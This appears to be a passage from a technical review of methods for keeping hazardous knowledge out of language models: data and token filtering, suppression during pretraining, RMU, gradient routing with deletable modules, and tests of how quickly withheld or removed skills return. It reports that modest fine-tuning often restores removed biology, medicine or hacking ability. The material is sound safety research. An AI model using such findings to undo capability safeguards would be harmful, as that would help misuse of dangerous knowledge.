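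Someone determined to add the knowledge could run 10,000 steps without much difficulty. The training took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good text, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That is plausible for secret or scattered knowledge, but nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model learns from it.

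The experiment's conditions were also unusually favorable to the filter. The filter's keywords came from documents collected on the subject being tested, and the experiment later used the same documents as fine-tuning text. A developer worried about a danger that nobody has catalogued would have no such keyword list.

### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can use knowledge in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

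Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. It disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, so those models often failed even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the question.

How much this matters depends on what the user already has. Someone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt could also read it, so the model adds less than it would by supplying the facts itself. But the model can still explain a paper the user doesn't understand, and with a search tool it can find the paper too. The developer of a closed model could also make use of this weakness by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and connecting it only for users it trusts.

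Besides filtering, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and added the rewritten documents to the last stage of training. This slowed later learning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

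Filtering seems to remove knowledge better than behaviour. Earlier studies removed toxic text from pretraining and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no rare information to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, so removing examples of this behaviour doesn't prevent it. But a technical fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that has seen none of them usually can't reconstruct it.

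### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only two sentences of a page about farming are about disease. Short passages like these can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on web pages chosen for their educational value, and tried to keep out medicine while preserving biology. With loss masking, the model read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. With removal, it wasn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaced each one so that the model never read it.

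To find the medical tokens, they selected about 600 features related to medicine from a sparse autoencoder trained on another language model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on all the pretraining text.

At the same level of medical ignorance, filtering tokens did less harm to biology than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a loss of computing power:

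$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, $L$ is that model's loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)$ is the computation ordinary training needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. If training the token-removal model took 7,000 hours, ordinary training on the same hardware would reach the same loss on medical text in about one hour.

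The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain because it seems to come from extending the trend for ordinary training to models smaller than any that were trained. Computation in runs of this kind grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the smallest model would have used about 1/900 as much as the largest. Other tests still leave little doubt that the effect was large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Graders scored the correctness of the filtered models' written answers ten to twenty times lower than the unfiltered model's.

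Removing medical words from the training data (token filtering) also made models easier to teach to refuse health questions. After training on refusals to health questions, these models refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Token filtering would be less useful for refusing some medical questions and answering others, since these models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

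When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by discarding anything remotely suspicious and training a larger model on the rest, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

### Unlearning against filtering

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed to return to the unfiltered model's loss, using the learning rate that worked fastest for each. For comparison, they applied RMU, the method that scrambles activations, to a model that had trained on everything. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed a thirteenth as much text as the model trained with medical words removed, a third as much as the loss-masking model, and two-thirds as much as the document-filtered one.

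These figures show how much a relearning ratio depends on the control. With the document-filtered model as the never-taught control, RMU's ratio is 0.67, which might suggest that RMU destroyed most of the model's medical knowledge. With token removal as the control, the ratio is 0.08, which clearly indicates suppression. The second control is better because a document filter lets through medical text in pages on other subjects, and a model that already knows some medicine learns the rest faster.

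Before any fine-tuning, filtering set larger models further back in medicine than smaller ones, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their pretraining tokens, after either filtering or RMU. That share fell faster with size for RMU, so filtering's advantage grew. Marosi and Antal had found a similar pattern in chess, where stronger models needed less data to learn a withheld skill.

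Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could eventually become less effective as models grow. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few given in a prompt. The models in their experiments were far too small to test this.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the discarded text to use. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the pretraining tokens, and trained models of up to a billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. With the simplest kind of optimiser, that step would be

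$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\, D_F)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is its loss on the medical documents $D_F$, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the direction that raises this loss fastest, and $\eta$ is the current learning rate. The multiplier $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, as it did in Doshi and Stickland's tests, but here it did little general damage. Ordinary training continued between the suppression steps and could repair other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six more refined objectives on a small model, including entropy maximisation, but none balanced resistance and general quality better.

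The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size on new medical text.

| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
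| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the text required by about 20. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the model they had already filtered, so the 0.15 million tokens in the RMU column measure what RMU adds to filtering, not how well RMU removes medicine from a model that has learned it. When Rathi and Radford used RMU on an unfiltered model, that model relearned medicine with less text than a document-filtered one.

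DETER's relearning ratio is about 20 with the filtered model as the control, whereas complete destruction of the capability would bring it only to about 1. Part of the excess could come from an imperfect control, since the document filter let through some medicine that the suppression steps may have erased. Token filtering gives a rough check on this because it leaves less medicine behind. The token-filtered model still needed only 0.23 million tokens to relearn medicine, and DETER's ratio against it is about 9. Most of the extra resistance must therefore be obstruction, meaning that suppression changed the model's weights in a way that makes medicine slower to learn.

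The obstruction involves more than a worse starting position. Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model did worse on medical questions than the DETER model, but it caught up using a fourteenth as much text. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the effect of the running averages of past steps that an optimiser keeps. They normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one shared set in a model of 224 million weights, the model's loss on medical text rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, yet it needed less text to recover. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

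Obstruction is useful to a developer, but someone might find a way to train around it, as Rosati and colleagues proved possible for their own defence. If a model is ignorant instead, they still have to supply the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model but didn't try every way of altering the models. Even plain filtering may owe some of its success to obstruction, as *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues of *Deep Ignorance*.

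Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made models harder to restore than starting at the beginning, even with the same number of suppression steps. At 521 million weights, the later start raised the ratio from 13.5 to 16 but did more harm to the model's performance in biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that, early in training, a model hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppression damages both. Larger models may separate them sooner.

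All these barriers are low in absolute terms. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's loss. With filtering alone, this took about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. With DETER, it took about 20 times as many, or 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining. This is far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because matching a small model's loss on medical text is much easier than answering expert questions. Some of that loss depends on the style of medical papers, which a model can pick up without learning much medicine. On medical questions, the DETER model still scored below the filtered one after about 16 million tokens, although by then it did no worse than the token-filtered model.

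The steep rise with model size is encouraging, but it comes from four fairly small models, each pretrained once. Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that it will continue in larger models or hold for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

### A released model with less hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the state of the art in AI hacking, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

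Kimi K3.1 Pro did not start from filtered pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an existing model, Kimi K3, with much more training added. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise during this added training. It traced the rise to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

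It then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts per task. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek 85.7%.

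The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts prevented 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The rest of the improvement came from training that Moonshot had kept. Maier calls the effect measurable but limited, and notes that 81% is a high score for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download.

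The difference from biology is probably due to the kind of capability involved. The WMDP questions ask for particular facts, which a model can't easily work out. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, which Moonshot was trying to improve in the model. The chess models that learned to answer checks without ever seeing one are a closer parallel to Kimi K3 than the models in *Deep Ignorance* are. Kimi K3 had also learned some hacking before the cuts began, and nothing in the process was designed to remove it.

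The published accounts of the release describe no relearning test, so the amount of fine-tuning needed to close the 9.5-point gap is unknown. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, which would let outside researchers fine-tune the model and measure that amount. But they would have trouble calculating a relearning ratio, because that requires a version of the model that never learned to hack, and Kimi K3 could already hack.

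Moonshot also argues that hacking skills help defenders, who can use an open-weight model to check old software that rarely gets a security review. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material. The developer could avoid that extra training by keeping the capability in a separate set of weights in the original model and deleting those weights from the public version.

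## Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) is a way of training a model so that its knowledge of one subject collects in weights that the developer can later delete.

### Why the knowledge collects in one place

Before training, the developer reserves a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. The remaining weights are shared by all subjects. For each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects the loss, and normally changes every weight accordingly. In the simplest form of gradient routing, it first multiplies the gradient by a mask:

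$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta\,\ell)$$

This is an ordinary training step except for the mask $m$, which contains a 1 for each weight the text may update and a 0 for every other weight. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry. Suppose a sentence about viruses gives a gradient of 0.4 for both a shared weight and a reserved one, and the learning rate is 0.01. The reserved weight falls by 0.004 and the shared one doesn't change. The model still uses its shared weights to predict the sentence, so the reserved weights don't need to encode grammar as well.

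Unlabelled text can change every weight, but most of what the model learns from it about the subject tends to end up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. The pressure to raise the probability $p$ of the correct word is proportional to $1 - p$. If the reserved weights have already raised $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the pressure is a ninth as strong, and the shared weights have much less left to learn.

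In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the training signal for a single word, "California", to one number in the model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Deleting the reserved weights can also damage the rest of the model. In a 0.7-billion-weight model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments to the reserved weights. Deleting those weights raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then retrained it on two biology documents, which is a very light test of relearning. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

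Experiments on a smaller model trained on children's stories compared gradient routing with filtering. When every target story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after an adjustment for its general damage. Gradient routing outperformed filtering only when some labels were missing.

### Text with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the weights directly, as in the formula above. The 2024 version blocked the training signal at the activations. That distorted the gradients of other weights and still let target text change some weights outside the reserved group. SGTM divides text into three kinds:

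| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | In use | Reserved only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Set to zero | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | In use | All |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on some ordinary text teaches the shared weights to work without them, so deletion does less harm.

To see how much unlabelled text teaches the shared weights, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and withheld the labels from part of the Spanish. They then defined

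$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data}}$$

One model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, here 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Smaller models leaked more than the largest, which had 64 million weights and whose leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label.

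However, these labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, and the reserved weights may have learned little that helps predict such text.

### How slowly the biology returns

The relearning test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. In each layer, SGTM reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

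Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The last column gives the relearning ratio, with the strictly filtered model as the control.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
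| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

By this measure, RMU had suppressed the model's knowledge of biology, while the SGTM model was indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on biology. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data.

The SGTM model was also slightly worse at predicting general text, as if it had lost 5% of its training compute, and a weaker model might learn anything more slowly. To check whether this explained the slow recovery, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with earlier versions of the filtered models, saved when their loss on general text was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered version, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered version's for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore can't be the main reason. But SGTM's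 biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered version's, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

A more serious reservation is that the SGTM model had never learned much biology. Even with the reserved weights in place, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The test therefore shows that SGTM can prevent a model from learning a subject, but provides less evidence about whether it can delete a capability the model has fully learned.

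Looser masks and more reserved neurons produced a model that was much better at biology before deletion, matching a baseline trained with 70% of the compute. After deletion, that figure fell to 12%, compared with 5% for the weakly filtered model. The relearning test covered only the stricter version, so it is unclear how easily this more capable model would relearn biology.

### Modules for several subjects

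Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), came from the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each subject. The output of these parts of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

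where $E_1$ is the shared network, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Four switches give $2^4 = 16$ configurations from one training run.

The model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject. Each module learned from every batch on its own subject. The shared weights also learned from about half of those batches, which improves the model's general representations but lets knowledge of the subject leak into the shared weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule that freezes the shared weights whenever the model trains on a module's subject. During a fifth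 of the general batches, the training program switched on one random module so that the model would work with or without it.

Roland and colleagues measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that a model predicts a subject as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens of each removed subject.

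| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering, then LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Entropy maximisation, applied after ordinary training, gave the lowest score on the removed subjects before fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards, as one would expect if the capability had only been suppressed. GRAM came close to matching filtering while using a fifth of the training compute, but somewhat more of the removed capability returned after fine-tuning.

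The LoRA model's shared weights were trained only on filtered text, then frozen while added weights learned each subject. This model resisted fine-tuning slightly better than GRAM, but GRAM's modules worked better together. When all four subjects were switched on instead of virology alone, GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95, while the LoRA model's fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

GRAM also stayed close to filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With virology kept and the other subjects removed, Roland and colleagues report these scores for the removed subjects after fine-tuning:

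| Weights | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The steep fall partly reflects an easier test. Every model got the same 500,000 tokens per subject, which was about 22% of a subject's original training text for the smallest model but 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes were also trained only once. Each score is relative to a baseline of the same size, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

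### When deletion destroys a capability

Deleting weights destroys whatever was stored only in them, so nobody who downloads the remaining weights can switch the deleted module back on. Whether the capability itself is destroyed depends on how much of it the remaining weights also learned.

Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories by varying how often text on the target topics updated the shared weights. When it never did, the target topics scored 0.69 after the module was deleted and 0.78 after fine-tuning. When it always did, the scores were 0.89 and 0.97, so the capability survived deletion, and a little fine-tuning brought the model almost level with one trained on everything. Stricter isolation also lowered the score on the kept topics, from 1.04 when target-topic text always updated the shared weights to 0.88 when it never did.

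Missing labels also cause leakage. In models with 400 million weights, trained with only half the text labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects before fine-tuning and 0.76 after. Filtering scored 0.85 both times because the filtered model had learned from the unlabelled half. A similar GRAM model trained with every label had scored 0.52 and 0.72, so losing half the labels did only modest harm.

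In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained the shared weights on all the data and still found that deletion worked for single facts. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, giving each article its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Training on a fact found in only one article updates both the shared neurons and the article's own. Training on other articles constantly disturbs the shared neurons, so the article's own neurons learn the fact first. After that, little error remains to train the shared neurons on the fact, and whatever they had learned of it fades.

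Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts unique to it, much as retraining without the article did, but left facts that also appeared elsewhere. A dangerous skill described in many articles would therefore survive the deletion of any one article's neurons, unless the developer had assigned all those articles to the same neurons. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the Harry Potter books, treating them as a single source. Their model resisted retraining, which reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

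### Larger models and entangled knowledge

Researchers have tested SGTM and GRAM only by measuring how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and have not tried either method on a model near the frontier. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning or RLHF, would weaken the separation. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM models, like models trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

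*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion weights, but its aim is to remove unwanted behaviours, and it does so with weights added to a frozen pretrained model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable weights after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on models whose layers contain many parallel networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts used much more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, and deletes the copies.

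Deletion left some of the knowledge behind because it had already spread, so Jin and colleagues used a light round of RMU to remove what remained. One version of Qwen3.5 then scored 32.4% on WMDP biology. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. However, REX puts the removable experts back for later training and deletes them again afterwards, so the result is better evidence about a developer's own further training than about what an outsider could recover from the released model.

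Even perfect isolation can't remove what a model learns about a subject from ordinary text. With only virology switched on, GRAM's scores on the removed subjects were 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Leakage explains little of the cybersecurity score, because the LoRA model's shared weights never trained on the cybersecurity papers and still scored 0.72. Most of what remained must have come from general web pages, scientific papers and code. A developer could route more of that text to the cybersecurity module, but deleting the module would then also remove ordinary programming knowledge.

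## Removed skills compared with skills never taught

A model that was never taught a skill may still have picked up much of it from ordinary text. Marosi and Antal measured how much of a skill such models lack, and compared them with models that had learned the skill and then lost it. Their experiments covered chess, the board game Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text, and used models with up to 7 billion weights.

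### Target thinning and background loss

The chess models were trained on games written as text, with one token per move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and must get the king out of danger. To withhold this skill, Marosi and Antal left every move in the text but switched off the training signal for replies to check. The model still received those replies as input and used them to predict later moves, but training did not correct its predictions of the replies themselves. They call this target thinning, and varied the share of replies that kept the training signal, from all of them to none. The loss masking that Rathi and Radford applied to medical words works the same way.

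Two models may respond to check differently because one is better at chess overall, rather than because of the withheld training. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with equal background loss, which is a model's average error in predicting moves other than responses to check in games it had not seen. Such models have made the same progress on the rest of chess, so any difference in how they handle check should come from the withheld training.

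This works because background loss almost determines how good an ordinarily trained model is at a given skill. Across 98 training runs covering 21 skills, curves fitted to other runs predicted the model's skill level with a median error of 0.031 logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so at a score of 75% this error is about 0.6 percentage points.

The effect of withholding only part of the training signal was predictable in chess:

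$$\text{odds}_f = f \times \text{odds}_1 + (1-f) \times \text{odds}_0$$

The odds are the probability a model gives to legal replies divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. $f$ is the share of replies that kept their training signal, and $\text{odds}_1$ and $\text{odds}_0$ are the odds for a fully taught and a never-taught model with the same background loss. Suppose the fully taught model's odds are 19 (a 95% chance of a legal reply) and the never-taught model's are 1 (a 50% chance). A model that kept a tenth of the signal would have odds of 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, or a 74% chance. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples can therefore let through about half of the improvement in the chance of a legal reply.

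Without being fitted to the partly taught models, the formula predicted the results of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.039 logits. It did worse on Othello, molecules, brackets and English grammar, with errors between 0.26 and 1.7 logits.

The gap between taught and never-taught chess models widened as both improved. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, the odds of a legal reply grew fivefold for the fully taught model but only 1.5-fold for the never-taught model.

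### Four ways of losing a skill

To compare removing a skill with never teaching it, Marosi and Antal took chess models that could answer check and removed the skill in four ways. Two methods stopped the training signal for replies to check and continued ordinary training, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. The third applied gradient ascent to those replies, and the fourth scrambled the model's activations in positions with a check, as RMU does. Marosi and Antal matched each treated model with a never-taught model that had nearly the same background loss, then trained all the models with the full training signal.

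The treated models usually started with higher scores, which would have given them an unfair lead. Marosi and Antal therefore waited until the never-taught model reached the treated model's starting score. From there, they counted the tokens each model needed to put 60% of its probability on legal moves. They repeated the experiment with the chemical notation rule that a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes, and with subject–verb agreement in English.

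| Skill | Model size (weights) | Tokens a never-taught model needed, relative to a model that once had the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Answering check | 9.7–163 million | 5–20 times |
| Closing rings in molecules | 9.7–24 million | 4–11 times |
| Subject–verb agreement | 300 million | 0.8–2.7 times |

The chess range probably understates the difference because it excludes 26 of the 52 treated models. Those 26 had already reached the target when the training signal for check returned.

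A second test used ordinary chess training with replies to check left out. Models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent still recovered most of it within 12 steps. Their king-safety score, the share of probability placed on legal replies rather than on moves that leave the king attacked, rose to 0.81–0.91. The same training changed the scores of never-taught models by less than 0.03. It could not have taught the skill that quickly, so gradient ascent had only suppressed it.

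Some models did not recover without target examples. In the molecule experiments, models that had stopped receiving the signal for closing rings stayed near zero on that skill when ordinary training continued, and so did models with scrambled activations. But when the signal returned, they relearned the skill in one to three steps.

The weaker result for English grammar is harder to interpret. Whether treated by stopping the signal or by gradient ascent, the models still preferred the correct verb form with a probability of 0.61–0.74, compared with 0.50–0.51 for models never trained on it. The comparison therefore began when the never-taught models had already learned part of the skill. It also includes only seven treated models, because five others were already at the target.

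Standard gradient ascent hardly affected this skill. It made both "is" and "are" less probable, so the model's choice between them barely changed. Marosi and Antal had to change the objective to target that choice directly. Anyone who measured forgetting by the probability of the correct word would have seen a large drop, even though the grammar had survived.

### What the never-taught models lacked

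The never-taught chess models could pick good replies to check, but they often failed to respond to it. The largest one examined closely, with 64 million weights, put 48% of its probability on moves that the check made illegal, compared with 2% for a fully taught model. But its most probable legal reply matched the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully taught model and 30% for random choice.

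When the training signal returned, the first eight steps cut the probability of ignoring the check from 48% to 14% but didn't change how the model ranked the legal replies. These steps used about a million tokens, 0.9% of what an untrained network of the same size needed to reach the target. Most of the apparent skill learning was the model adding one missing rule to abilities it already had.

The same was true of models trained on games with no checks at all, which had never read a reply to one. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two moves, one legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A model that ranked the moves without using the board would never prefer the legal move on both. The largest of these models did so in 78% of pairs.

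*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside language. A market-forecasting model retrained without data from 2020 predicted that year with a skill score of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the original. Using unlearning to push the original model's skill on 2020 towards zero also lowered its skill in a later test year from 0.49 to 0.42. Unlearning that aims for zero skill therefore removes more than the model learned from the 2020 data, and weakens some abilities the developer wants to keep.

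A skill that returns quickly on one kind of example may still be missing on another. One model was trained on chess games without checks, then on 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check. Its probability of making a legal move rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that kind. But it fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal reply was to block the check with another piece, which can't be done against a knight.

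### The falling cost of a withheld skill

The route comparison supports using never-taught models as controls for removal, but it doesn't show that adding a withheld skill takes a lot of training. Marosi and Antal restored the training signal at many points in the models' training and compared how many tokens the models needed to learn the skill with how many an untrained network of the same size would need. From the best checkpoint of each chess run, the never-taught models needed at most 0.10–0.78% as many tokens.

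These figures leave out 50 preparatory steps, which rebuilt the optimiser's running averages without using any replies to check. Including those steps raises them to 3.1–7.5%. The smaller figures better indicate how much target data someone would have to find, and the larger ones how much training they would have to do in total.

A trained model might learn anything faster than an untrained one. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a false rule, using a fixed table to replace each correct reply to check with another move. An untrained network needed about as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one (within 6%). The chess models that were never taught the skill needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one, so much of their advantage was specific to real chess.

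Part of the advantage was general, though, because a good chess model learned even an arbitrary rule about chess positions much faster than an untrained network. In one set of runs from the best checkpoints, the true rule took 0.23–0.78% of the tokens an untrained network needed. The false rule took 12.0 to 16.6 times as many tokens as the true rule, which was still at most about 13% of what the untrained network needed. Knowing how chess works reduced the tokens needed by a further factor of 12 or more.

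The cost also fell as the models improved at the rest of chess. Once a model had made enough general progress, the cost followed

$$\text{cost} \approx 10^{\,a + b x}, \qquad x = \text{logit}(\text{target}) - \text{logit}(\text{score of a fully taught model})$$

The formula gives the number of tokens needed as a fraction of the number an untrained network needs. The fully taught model has the same size and background loss as the never-taught one, and the formula applies when the fully taught model's score is above the target, so $x$ is negative. For chess, $a = -0.53$ and $b = 1.12$. If the target is 60% and the fully taught model scores 80%, $x$ is −0.98 and the fraction is about 2.4%. If it scores 90%, $x$ is −1.79 and the fraction is about 0.3%. Each further logit reduced the fraction roughly tenfold in chess and English grammar, and fourfold in molecules. At the same value of $x$, the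 fraction was about half as large for a model ten times the size.

The never-taught model's score was a poor guide to how hard the skill would be to add. Among models with scores near the bottom of the range, ranking by $x$ put 85% of pairs in the right order of difficulty, while ranking by score did so for 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In molecules, a never-taught model gave the ring-closing digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two steps of training. Failing a test of a dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence that the capability would be hard to add. A developer would also need to know how well an equally advanced model does when trained on the withheld material.

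Adding the skill required only small changes to the network. Training a single upper layer or a modest set of LoRA weights took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole network, but still far fewer than an untrained network needed. In the 64-million-weight models, Marosi and Antal also took the weight change that had taught one checkpoint to respond to check and added it, without training, to later checkpoints of the same run. The change was 1.5% of the overall size of the weights, and it brought the probability of legal moves to 58–65% in all the later checkpoints.

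### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion weights

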